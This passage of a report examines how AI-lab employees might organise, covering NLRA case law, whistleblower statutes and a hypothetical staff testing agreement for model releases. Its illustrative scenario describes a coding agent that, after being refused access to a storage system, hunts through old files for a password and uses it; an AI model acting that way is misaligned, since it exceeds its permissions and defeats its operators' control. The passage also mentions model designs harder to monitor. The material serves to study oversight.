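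Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with Tan and a fellow organiser, Clarissa Redwine, puts the decline earlier, claiming that AI has already helped erode tech workers' power. Layoffs support this for the industry as a whole. By mid-June, technology companies had cut close to 400,000 jobs since the start of 2025, according to Bansal. Researchers with scarce skills are in a better position than most of those workers. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that the company was very worried about people leaving and hadn't laid anyone off in years, though organisers have a reason to overstate their leverage.

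Even when workers are scarce, a strike might not hurt their employer quickly. Liguori says that systems such as Gemini and ChatGPT need constant maintenance and that their owners "cannot afford strikes". That seems more true of the engineers who keep the service running than of the researchers. A finished model can keep serving customers while the researchers who trained it are on strike, so their strike would mainly delay the next model. In a close race with other developers, a delay of even a few weeks might be enough to hurt the company.

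AI agents could weaken both groups if managers used them to cover for strikers. A company would still need people to check the agents' work, and those people might be harder to replace than the people who write code. That would help evaluators and on-call engineers, at least until the company trusted one AI system to check another.

DeepMind employees say they want to unionise before management can claim that automation has made them replaceable. Their campaign took 21 months to reach the CAC, so even a fast legal process might leave little time. An American union that signed a contract while its members were still hard to replace could enforce it until it expired, even if AI took over much of their work in the meantime.

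## What can employees do together without a recognised union?

Staff at an American AI company can form a group, make joint demands and go on strike without winning recognition first. The National Labor Relations Act protects them from dismissal if they are acting over their own working conditions, but mostly not if they are acting only for the public's benefit. A group worried about dangerous models would therefore have to connect its demands to its members' jobs, or rely on being hard to replace.

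### Scott Alexander's proposal

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed that safety-minded AI employees start informal groups without seeking union recognition. He suggested that people who find the word "union" too adversarial could call their group something like "OpenAI Research Council".

His argument depends mainly on the scarcity of good AI researchers. He estimates that each is worth tens of millions of dollars, and companies can barely replace them. He thinks that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their employer would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. They could also strike over something unrelated to their jobs, because although they would lose their legal protection from dismissal, the company would still be reluctant to fire them.

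Alexander also thinks some executives would welcome such a group. When a company promises to let in outside evaluators, nobody inside can enforce the promise, so outsiders have little reason to believe it. The promise is more credible if employees will investigate any breach and complain publicly.

The proposal's most ambitious part is a pact between staff at rival companies. In Alexander's example, OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's organisers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, neither company has to worry about the other racing ahead. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could still build one, but he hopes such a pact would give the industry a standard or governments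 a starting point.

He is probably right that scarcity would protect a few star researchers better than the NLRB could, but it is less clear how many less senior employees it would protect. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and Google fired 50 protesters in 2024, despite the publicity. These cases don't refute him, because neither company faced a dozen leading researchers threatening to leave together. But people with less leverage would need the law more.

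### When the danger is to someone else

In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the NLRA protected workers without a union who walked out of a cold machine shop. Seven of the shop's eight machinists had left after the furnace broke down on a bitterly cold day, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court stressed that, with no representative to speak for them, they "had to speak for themselves as best they could".

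Workers who walk out like this don't have to be right about the danger. *Unsafe Working Conditions* (Ashford and Katz, 1977) describes a later case in which employees cleaning a silo left because of bad weather and poor visibility. The NLRB asked only whether they had left because they thought the conditions were unsafe. By the same reasoning, AI evaluators who stopped work because they believed reading violent transcripts was harming them wouldn't first need a medical study.

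Employees' position changes if the people in danger are outside the workforce. During a heatwave in the summer of 2002, parts of a nursing home near Buffalo, New York, had no central air-conditioning. Several residents went to hospital, some with symptoms of dehydration. Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, and Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, called a state hotline for complaints about patient care. The home fired Reed and suspended Gunnersen.

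In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB ruled 3–2 that the home had not broken the NLRA. All five members agreed that the two women had acted together. But the majority held that they had acted for the residents, whereas the Act protects "employees' interests as employees". The majority commended them for making the call and suggested that state whistleblower law might help them.

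Both women later testified that the call wasn't about the staff, and the majority thought the facts supported their testimony. Reed had pretended to be a resident's relative, though she had also mentioned on the phone that staff had no water and that she was very hot, which sounds like a complaint about working conditions. The majority added that the Act might have protected employees who complained that they were too thirsty to care for patients.

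Ronald Meisburg, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that patients' well-being is in effect a health care facility's "product". He argued that factory workers may care about the goods they make, but the nature of those goods isn't one of their working conditions. An AI company would find this opinion very useful for arguing that model safety isn't a working condition either. The two dissenting members thought patient care was inseparable from the working conditions of the people who provide it, and an evaluator could say much the same about model safety.

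The majority distinguished an earlier case about nurses who had complained about their own staffing levels. Those nurses were protected even though they also worried about patients. The National Law Review reports that the NLRB has even let employees of hospital contractors tell the media that low staffing harms patients. The way staff word a complaint could therefore decide whether they keep their jobs:

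- "Three of us can't check all of the agent's alerts, and we are missing serious ones." This concerns workload, so the NLRA would probably protect it.
- "Managers are pressing us to sign test reports we think are false." They could be disciplined for refusing, so they would have a good case.
- "This model could help someone make a biological weapon." This concerns the public, and the company could probably fire employees for saying it together.

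Staff would still need to be truthful about their motives, since a lawyer can ask about them under oath. They should also connect their public statements to the workplace dispute. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute with it. AI researchers who denounced a model in the press without mentioning their working conditions would run a similar risk.

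No later decision is known to have overturned the nursing-home ruling. In 2023, however, the NLRB ruled that the Act can protect employees who support people who aren't employees, such as unpaid interns, if this could also benefit the employees themselves. Interns might support the employees in a later dispute, but it would be hard to argue that the general public would. The board's present Republican majority seems more likely to narrow the 2023 ruling than to extend it.

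### What strikers risk

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1938, American employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. The company can't fire the strikers for striking, but when they offer to return, it can tell them that their jobs are taken and put them on a list for future vacancies. Alexander accepts this but argues that AI companies couldn't replace many researchers at once. On-call engineers and contracted raters would be at greater risk of being replaced. An employer can't permanently replace workers who strike over its breach of the NLRA, such as firing an organiser.

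For a staff group, refusing only the work it objects to, as in the looped transformer example, would be much riskier than a full strike. The NLRA generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and collect their pay but choose which assignments to do. The company could lawfully discipline researchers who refused to build the new design but kept working on everything else. If they objected because the design would add to their workload or threaten their jobs, they would do better to walk out completely.

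They would also need to time a walkout carefully. As the NLRB explained in *Bethany Medical Center*, workers can lose protection if they leave suddenly without taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable, imminent damage to the employer's plant, equipment or products. On-call engineers who walked out while an AI agent was changing a live computer system would risk losing protection. They could reduce that risk by first shutting the agent down safely or handing control to a manager.

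An informal group has two advantages over a recognised union. It has no duty to bargain, so the rule against insisting on subjects outside the mandatory list doesn't apply to it, and it hasn't signed a no-strike clause.

#### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502 of the Act gives extra protection to employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". Stopping work for this reason doesn't count as a strike, so they can do it even if their contract has a no-strike clause.

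A job that is always dangerous usually doesn't count as abnormally dangerous. In a case that Ashford and Katz quote, the NLRB held that inherently dangerous work doesn't become abnormally dangerous "merely because employee patience with prevailing conditions wears thin". The danger must have increased. In another case, employees left a mill because the exhaust system was off and the air was so dusty that it hurt to breathe. The board refused to protect them because the system was shut off periodically.

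The most important case on slow-acting dangers began at TNS, a company in Jonesboro, Tennessee, that made armour-piercing ammunition from depleted uranium. The dust could cause cancer and damage the kidneys. Eight state inspections between September 1979 and May 1981 found problems at the plant. A joint committee of managers and workers also inspected it every month. In March 1981 the union warned that its roughly 100 members would stop work when their contract expired unless TNS fixed the problems. They walked out on 1 May. TNS hired permanent replacements and refused to take the workers back when they offered to return in February 1982.

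In *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999), the NLRB set out what its lawyers must prove in such cases:

1. The employees honestly believed that their working conditions were abnormally dangerous.
2. This belief was one cause of the stoppage, though it need not have been the only one.
3. Objective evidence supported the belief.
4. The danger they perceived was an immediate threat to employees' health or safety.

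The board decided that the TNS workers met the test and that an employer can't permanently replace workers who meet it. It ordered the company to reinstate the workers with back pay. Federal researchers had found that 52% of employees had more uranium than the plant's warning level in at least one urine sample.

In *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B* (2002), the Sixth Circuit accepted the board's reading of the law and agreed that the workers had honestly feared for their health. But it cancelled the board's order in the workers' favour because it found too little objective evidence of abnormal danger. It also thought it would be unfair to make TNS pay after the board had taken 17 years to reach its second decision. The court had deferred to the board's reading under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so even the ban on permanent replacement is less secure than it was.

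Very little AI work would pass this test. Staff who grow microbes to check a model's laboratory advice might qualify if the containment equipment failed. An AI agent that attacked another company's computers wouldn't make the developer's own office dangerous. A developer could also argue that its staff routinely study risky models, so the risk is normal for the job.

Alexander isn't worried by slow courts, because he thinks a case over a borderline tactic might not finish before AI matches human abilities. At TNS, however, the delay helped the company. A fired researcher may find another job quickly, but will no longer be at the first company to influence its next model.

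### Pacts between staff at rival companies

If the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed not to build looped transformers, they could face an antitrust case, because competitors generally can't agree to limit what they make. Companies that lose a private antitrust lawsuit pay three times the damage they caused. Workers have an exemption from antitrust law, which Congress began to create in 1914. Without it, employees who went on strike together for higher wages might be breaking the law against price-fixing.

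In *Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers a union that acts in its own interest and "does not combine with non-labor groups". In *Allen Bradley* (1945), an electricians' union in New York lost the exemption because it had joined a scheme with local businesses. Contractors had agreed to buy equipment only from local manufacturers who employed the union's members, and the manufacturers had agreed to sell in the city only to contractors who also employed them. This kept out competitors and raised prices. The union could lawfully have sought those jobs for its members on its own.

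In *Pennington* (1965), a case about the coal miners' union, the Court applied this principle to wages. A union may decide by itself to ask every employer for the same terms, but it may not agree with one group of employers to impose those terms on their competitors.

Alexander is therefore right that staff can coordinate with less antitrust risk than their employers. But he also wants the pacts to help well-meaning executives who are constrained from acting, and this use carries the greatest legal risk. If Sam Altman encouraged OpenAI's staff to arrange a matching strike threat at Anthropic, a court could see the staff as go-betweens for an agreement between the companies. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that his example may be borderline and that much would depend on whether it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Dario Amodei.

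The subject of the pact also matters. On the same day it decided *Pennington*, the Supreme Court upheld a contract that stopped a Chicago supermarket chain from selling meat in the evening. The butchers' union sought the limit because its members didn't want to work evenings, and the Court thought the sales rule was closely enough connected to their working hours. Staff at several AI companies could make a similar case for a common limit on night shifts during training runs, even if it slowed some releases. A pact against a model design because it might endanger the world would be harder to defend as a labour matter. An argument that researchers would lose their jobs to automation would be stronger, but only if it were sincere.

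OpenAI's organisers couldn't ask Anthropic's staff whether they would refuse a certain design without revealing that OpenAI was considering it. That could disclose a trade secret to a competitor, and the NLRA wouldn't necessarily protect the organisers from being fired. The two groups could instead discuss general principles, such as refusing to train any model whose reasoning evaluators can't read, but neither group could then easily check whether the other company was following the rule.

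### Unions that speak only for their members

The Alphabet Workers Union is an example of a more permanent group that operates without recognition. Google employees announced it in January 2021 with the support of the Communications Workers of America, a large American union. It is a members-only union, meaning that it represents only the people who join. It funds itself from members' dues and admits contractors as well as Google's own staff, so a rater and a research engineer can both belong.

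The union can run campaigns, advise members on their rights and help them file complaints with the NLRB. But it can't make Google bargain, because the NLRB has required employers to bargain only with unions that have majority support. Its members also can't claim the right to safety records that comes with the duty to bargain.

Members can still seek recognition in a smaller group. In April 2023, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Austin, Texas, voted 41 to 0 to be represented by the union. Google refused to bargain with them, arguing that it wasn't their employer. The contract they worked under ended before the courts settled the question.

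A company can also voluntarily sign a contract with a members-only union. The Supreme Court accepted such contracts in 1938. An AI developer could, for example, agree to give 60 evaluators the results of certain tests and not punish them for commenting on the results. The agreement would have to recognise the union as representing only its members, because an employer breaks the law if it recognises a minority union as the representative of the entire workforce. The main obstacle is that the company would have little reason to sign unless it already wanted to or feared losing the 60 people.

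### Committees that management creates

An AI company might prefer to set up its own safety committee, but this can be illegal even if everyone means well. In the 1930s, many employers created "company unions" they controlled to keep out independent unions, so the NLRA forbids an employer to dominate or support a labour organisation. The Act defines that term broadly, to include any committee in which employees take part and which deals with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or "conditions of work".

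In 1989 Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts in Indiana, set up committees of workers and managers to propose solutions to employees' complaints about changes to attendance bonuses and pay. Management chose the topics and set the size of each committee. The NLRB ruled in 1992 that the committees counted as labour organisations and that the company had unlawfully created and dominated them. The Seventh Circuit upheld the ruling in 1994.

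A safety committee can break the same rule. In a 1993 case about a DuPont chemical plant, the NLRB found several committees on safety and fitness unlawful because employees made proposals and managers accepted or rejected them. But it allowed the company's safety conferences, where staff shared experiences and ideas without making joint proposals to management.

An AI developer has several lawful options, including a staff committee that discusses only the company's models. Model safety is a weak subject for bargaining, but that helps here, because a committee that doesn't deal with conditions of work isn't a labour organisation. The committee could choose evaluations and comment on the results, but it would have to avoid on-call hours, evaluators' workloads and discipline. This limit would be awkward because understaffing is often the reason for a bad test.

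The company could also let a committee make decisions instead of recommendations. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the NLRB allowed employee committees at a can factory in Texas because they exercised real authority over matters such as production and safety. In the board's view, the committees weren't bargaining with management because they were doing part of its job. A committee that could order an extra evaluation would probably be safer legally than one that could only ask for it. But it would be easier to argue that its members are managers, who can't unionise.

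Employees could avoid most of these problems by creating the group themselves, choosing its members, writing its rules and deciding what to raise. The company could still meet the group and let members attend meetings on paid time, which the Act expressly allows. If the group also dealt with pay or hours, a large computing budget from the company for the group's own tests might count as unlawful support. American coal miners can name a safety representative without a union under their own statute, but AI staff have no similar law.

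### What whistleblower laws protect

The majority in the nursing-home case pointed to whistleblower law as an alternative, but many such laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The need for broader protection became clear in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that current law might not have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger behind the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. The paper argues for a new statute, but its account fits the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter.

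California, the EU and Congress have each tried to fill the gap, though the federal proposal is still a bill:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Should have covered AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Not known to have passed |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
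| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act itself | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Updates to the person reporting | Monthly, through an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Acknowledgement within seven days, and feedback normally within three months | None required |

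#### California

SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than many people assume. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A member of a risk team would normally qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same fault might not, and a contracted rater would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

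The threshold for reporting a danger is also high. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning limited to Hugging Face's systems would probably not have met this threshold. An evaluator who knew that the company had broken its published safety framework might have a better case, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

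The law gives people who report a problem through a large developer's internal channel a small but unusual right to information. Each month, the developer must tell them how the investigation is going and what it has done. This right covers only the case the person raised, so an employee who reported a faulty alert would hear about that alert but couldn't ask for other incident files. The developer must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

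#### The European Union

The EU's directive covers more people than SB 53 and isn't limited to disasters. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An employee who learned that a company had skipped a required evaluation could report this internally or go directly to the authorities. They could also go public in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent.

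The protection depends on each country's own legislation. It would probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco, even if the model were sold in Europe. It also wouldn't normally help DeepMind's London staff, because Britain has left the EU.

#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* bill would protect more people and cover more kinds of reports than SB 53. A contractor could report a substantial danger without proving that 50 people might be hurt. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, plus damages and legal costs. The person would complain to the Department of Labor first, but could usually go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. A company couldn't use an employment contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

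The list of people who may receive a report includes regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers, but not journalists, unions or outside evaluators such as METR. Colleagues also qualify if the employee reasonably believes they have the authority to investigate the problem. A staff safety committee with the power to investigate might therefore count, but an informal discussion group probably wouldn't.

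It is unclear whether Congress will pass the bill's protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on 5 November. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to start again.

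Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect SB 53 itself. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act would "federalize" the California law, according to a sponsor's office. Staff could gain or lose, depending on the whistleblower terms in the final text.

### No right to look

None of these laws gives employees a right to run a test, watch the logs or obtain records that the company hasn't already shown them. A researcher who suspects another team's agent is dangerous has little to disclose if they can't open its incident reports.

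The EU directive comes closest to helping such a person. It shields people who report a breach from liability for how they got the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Its preamble gives the examples of reading a co-worker's email and opening files that the person doesn't normally use for work. An engineer who opened another team's evaluation results and found a breach might therefore have a defence, if they had reasonable grounds to think the information was true. But if the company locked the results, the engineer couldn't force it to give access.

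Employees can also expose themselves by looking at internal documents. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to disclose it may read it more than most. He also notes that a company can easily identify a whistleblower who has already complained internally about the same problem. His contacts recommend speaking first to Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to tech workers. If an agreement entitled elected representatives to read incident reports routinely, a company could infer much less from the access log about what any of them intended.

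## What could a testing agreement at an AI developer contain?

No known union contract covers the safety of an AI model that the employer builds. The closest contracts cover AI that employers use at work. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) collects workplace technology clauses from more than 175 American agreements. Two recent contracts, at a Microsoft subsidiary and a large health care provider, show how much employers have been willing to agree to.

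### Notice at ZeniMax and a task force at Kaiser

About 300 video game testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft subsidiary behind Fallout and Doom, ratified their first contract on 20 June 2025, according to Tech Edition's *ZeniMax QA workers secure first-ever U.S. union contract with Microsoft* (2025). Reaching it took more than two years and a vote to authorise a strike, even though Microsoft had promised not to oppose the union. Game File's *The unlikely path to Microsoft's landmark deal with ZeniMax workers* reports that the contract includes AI terms from an earlier agreement. The main term, quoted in Purifoy's *Microsoft AI Deal With AFL-CIO Is Step to Broader Standards* (2023), requires the company to inform the union when AI or other automation "may impact work performed" by members.

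Kaiser Permanente's agreement covers the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser staff. Negotiators approved the AI terms in August 2025. After two strikes over pay and other issues, the two sides added the terms to each local contract in March 2026. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, which also reprints the text.

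| | ZeniMax | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When AI may affect members' work | When new AI will monitor staff's "productivity and/or performance" |
| Information | Nothing beyond the notice in the published terms | A task force hears about planned AI projects that affect two or more regions |
| Joint review | Bargaining over the effects, if the union asks | Five union and five management members discuss projects and make recommendations |
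| Disputes | Grievance, mediation and arbitration | For the notice on staff monitoring, only the procedures in local contracts |
| Known use | No public dispute | No public report that the task force has met |

Neither agreement covers the safety of a model that the employer builds, and neither lets workers run a test. The ZeniMax clause is narrower but easier to enforce. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* says Microsoft must negotiate before it deploys a new tool, but the union's summary, CODE-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining Yields First-of-its-Kind Tentative Agreement with Microsoft*, mentions only notice and, on request, bargaining over the tool's impacts. The published terms don't specify how early Microsoft must give notice. Caesars Entertainment, by contrast, must give Las Vegas hospitality workers six months' notice of new technology.

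Kaiser's staff can in principle get involved much earlier, but Kochan and colleagues concede that the agreement's statement of values sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". Kaiser announced on 16 April that members had ratified 52 local contracts (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026, *Alliance union agreements ratified*). The task force had to be in place within 120 days of ratification, so by mid-August at the latest.

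Politico journalists have enforced a stronger clause, though slowly. Their contract requires 60 days' notice of AI tools that would materially affect their jobs, and any AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, the union filed grievances in August 2024 over two tools that published text without an editor. An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, and Politico agreed to shut down both tools about six months later. NewsGuild was on the winning side, so its account may be partial.

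The Politico clause protected readers as well as jobs. The contract held the company to its own ethical standards, so the arbitrator didn't need to invent any. An AI developer's contract could similarly refer to the company's published safety framework. It would need much faster arbitration, though, because a 15-month process would be too slow for a release nine days away.

### An illustrative agreement

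The agreement below is an example written for this report. No union or company is known to have proposed it, and the numbers are only starting points for negotiation. It assumes an American developer that has recognised a union for 400 research, engineering and on-call staff.

1. **Testers.** The staff elect six colleagues for two-year terms. At least two must run evaluations in their normal jobs, and at least one must be on call. Nobody may test a model whose release they manage. The testers can bring in an outside expert from a list that the union and the company agree each January.
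2. **Vetting.** Testers and listed experts pass the same security checks as employees with similar access, before any incident arises. The company can reject someone only for a security reason that it gives in writing.
3. **Triggers.** The company gives 30 days' notice before it releases a new model or gives an existing agent new permissions, and the testers may run a test in that time. They may also run one after any incident that the company hasn't explained within 48 hours, with a written cause and evidence for it. Every Tuesday they get a list of the past week's alerts, including those that staff have closed.
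4. **Time and computing.** Each tester gets half a day a week on full pay, and up to five full days after a trigger. For each test, they can use 5% of the computing time that the company spent on its own evaluations of the model, with a minimum of 1,000 chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.
5. **Access.** All 400 staff can read a summary of each test and incident. The testers get full evaluation results and logs within 24 hours of asking, with colleagues' names hidden. Two of them can also read hazardous transcripts and question the unreleased model in a secure room. Nobody gets the model's weights or architecture, customers' data or legally privileged advice.
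6. **Confidentiality.** Testers may share what they learn only with one another, regulators and any outside evaluators the company has already let in. They can always tell staff that they have raised a concern and whether management has answered it.
7. **Reply.** The executive who decides on the release answers the testers' findings in writing within 48 hours, including at weekends. The release can't go ahead without an answer.
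8. **Halts.** Any two testers can pause an internal trial for up to four hours, once engineers have made it safe to stop. Four of the six can hold a release if they have written grounds to believe that the company hasn't met its own published release conditions. They can do this once per release, unless they find new evidence.
9. **Arbitration.** Both sides choose an arbitrator, a technical adviser and substitutes in advance. The arbitrator holds a hearing within 48 hours of a hold and rules within another 24. The ruling can end the hold or extend it once, by up to ten days. After that, the company decides.
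10. **Protection.** The company can't punish a tester for a test, report or halt made in good faith, even if the tester was wrong. The arbitrator can remove someone who abuses the role, but that person keeps their job.

Some of these terms come from other industries. The four-hour limit and the rule on removing testers are adapted from the coal miners' contract. An elected gatekeeper can ask a colleague what happened without telling managers who the colleague is, as at the airlines. The limits on access resemble those Anthropic set for METR's embedded evaluators.

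In Kaiser's negotiations, the unions wanted involvement from the "inception" of each project, while managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that people across the organisation made technology decisions. An AI developer could avoid some of that argument by using triggers for involvement that have a clear date. Kochan and colleagues also noticed that few managers in the talks chose Kaiser's technology, so the reply clause names the executive who decides on the release.

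### Nine days before a release

Suppose the company plans to release a coding agent on 18 March 2027. During an internal trial on 4 March, the agent opened a storage system it had no permission to use. An on-call engineer closed the resulting alert without recording a cause.

- **Tuesday 9 March.** A tester sees the closed alert on the weekly list. Five days have passed without an explanation, so the testers may investigate. At 3 p.m. they request the logs and pause the internal trial. Managers cut the agent's connection to the storage system and restart the trial at 7 p.m.
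- **Wednesday 10 March.** The logs arrive by 3 p.m. They show that after the system refused it access, the agent searched old files until it found a password. The gatekeeper speaks to the engineer, who had handled 40 alerts that night and assumed that someone had given the agent permission.
- **Thursday 11 March.** The testers recreate the situation with a fake password. They plan 300 runs, which would give them about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. The company spent 40,000 chip-hours on its own evaluations, so the testers have 2,000. Each run takes four, and the whole test takes 1,200.
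- **Friday 12 March.** The agent uses the fake password in 21 of the 300 runs, or 7%. The testers send their findings to the executive at 5 p.m.
- **Sunday 14 March.** The executive replies before the 5 p.m. deadline and refuses to delay the release. Customers will get a filter that hides passwords from the agent.
- **Monday 15 March.** The testers learn that nobody has tried the filter on this agent. The company's published conditions require it to test a safeguard before relying on it. At noon, the testers vote four to two to hold the release.
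- **Wednesday 17 March.** At the hearing, the company argues that the testers made the password unusually easy to find. The testers answer that the agent found a real one without their help.
- **Thursday 18 March.** The arbitrator rules at noon and extends the hold by a week so the company can test the filter. If the arbitrator had sided with the company, it could have released the agent that afternoon as planned.
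- **Tuesday 23 March.** With the filter on, the agent doesn't use the password in any of 300 runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, but the company has now met its own condition. It releases the agent on 25 March, a week late.

#### How the process could stall

The testers might easily have missed the alert. At 40 alerts a night, the weekly list would have 280 entries. Spending five minutes on each would take about 23 hours, nearly all of the six testers' ordinary shared allowance of 24 hours a week. In practice they would have to check a sample, or ask for software that picks out alerts without a recorded cause. They would also miss any incident that didn't set off an alert.

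They would have much less time if they learned of the incident on 16 March. They could still hold the release based on the logs, but they would probably go to the hearing without test results. The arbitrator might then have to risk either delaying a harmless product or releasing one that nobody understood.

The company could also avoid the process by describing a new agent as a minor update. The triggers clause partly prevents this by covering new permissions, but it doesn't cover changes to the agent's instructions, which could matter just as much. The company could also hand over raw logs without explaining them, so the union should demand a few hours with an engineer who knows the system.

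If the framework's release conditions were vague, such as a promise only to "take appropriate steps", the arbitrator would have little to enforce. The company could also weaken its conditions just before a release, so the agreement should apply the version in force when the company gave its 30 days' notice.

#### How people could abuse it

Testers could hold a release to pressure the company during pay talks. The arbitrator would normally end a baseless hold within three days, but that delay might matter a lot if a competitor were about to launch. The arbitrator could also remove the testers responsible, although their motive would be hard to prove.

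A tester who owns shares in the company might hesitate to delay a product just before the company goes public, or might sell shares after learning about a serious fault. The company would need to apply the same trading restrictions to testers as to executives with similar information.

Managers could also abuse the process by giving testers so much other work that nobody wants the role, or by passing them over for promotion without saying why. The protection clause covers punishment, but a tester would struggle to prove that a missed promotion was a punishment.

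### What a company could adopt tomorrow

An employer could introduce most of these clauses without a union or a new law. The table shows what it could and could not do alone.

| Clause | Could an employer adopt it tomorrow? | What would need recognition or a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and vetting | Yes | Recognition, to stop the company from changing the rules alone |
| Triggers, time and computing | Yes | Recognition to make them binding; a statute if the company refuses tests that concern only the public |
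| Access and confidentiality | Yes | Recognition gives a union a claim to records about working conditions; other records need the company's consent or a statute |
| Reply | Yes | Recognition, so that a union could enforce the deadline |
| Halts | Yes | Recognition to make them binding; a statute to impose a release hold on an unwilling company |
| Arbitration | Partly, by agreement with individual employees | Recognition, for a union to take the company to arbitration over the whole agreement |
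| Protection | Yes, in each tester's employment contract | Recognition for enforcement by the union; a statute for full protection when reporting to regulators |

Union recognition would not guarantee any of these clauses, and an American union probably couldn't insist on a release hold. Kaiser shows that an employer will sometimes negotiate over technology decisions it could make alone. But Kaiser had worked in partnership with its unions for 29 years, and no AI developer has a comparable history.

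An American company that acted alone would also have to comply with the law against company unions, for example by limiting the testers' role to the models themselves. In Britain, the agreement would need a written clause making it legally enforceable.

Outside firms would need separate terms. The developer could begin immediately by requiring its contractors to keep their logs and share them with the testers.

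## Would such rights make AI development safer?

No frontier developer is known to have tried these rights, so any answer has to rely on other industries and on argument. The evidence is strongest for workers' own safety. Unionized American coal mines had far fewer deaths than similar non-union mines. It is less clear that unions protect people outside the workforce, who would bear most of the risk from AI.

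### Deaths and injuries in coal mines

In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Stanford law professor Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. She matched the injuries that mines reported to the federal mine safety agency with Energy Department records of which mines had a union. Her sample covered more than 2,600 mines, and she adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity, mining method and past safety penalties.

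| Outcome | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | About 65% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations | About 24% fewer |
| All injuries | About 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | About 35% more |

The true figures could be quite different. Morantz's range is 29% to 83% for deaths and 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries.

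Differences in reporting likely explain why union mines had fewer deaths but more injuries overall. A company can hardly hide a death, but a miner with a sore back has to decide whether to report it, and may keep quiet for fear of the boss. If union mines were safer and their miners also reported more of their injuries, the results would look much like those in the table.

Nursing homes provide more direct evidence that unions increase reporting. *The Effect Of Labor Unions On Nursing Home Compliance* (Dean, McCallum and colleagues, 2023) found that only 40% of American homes obeyed a legal duty to send injury data to the government. Two years after unionising, homes were 31.1 percentage points more likely than non-union homes to send the data.

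Similarly, if elected staff at an AI developer started reading agents' logs, the company might record more incidents in the first year than in the year before, even if its agents were behaving better. Counting break-ins that the victims notice themselves would be a fairer measure, but these are probably too rare to show a trend quickly.

Morantz had no data on miners' experience or pay at each mine, and either could affect accidents. When she looked separately at the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower with a union, which could be due to chance. Deaths were about 62% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Morantz puts little weight on this test because more than half of those mines had also gone through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production.

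The study also measures the combined effect of everything a union does, including training miners and dealing with government inspectors, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the safety committee's right to inspect the mine or evacuate it.

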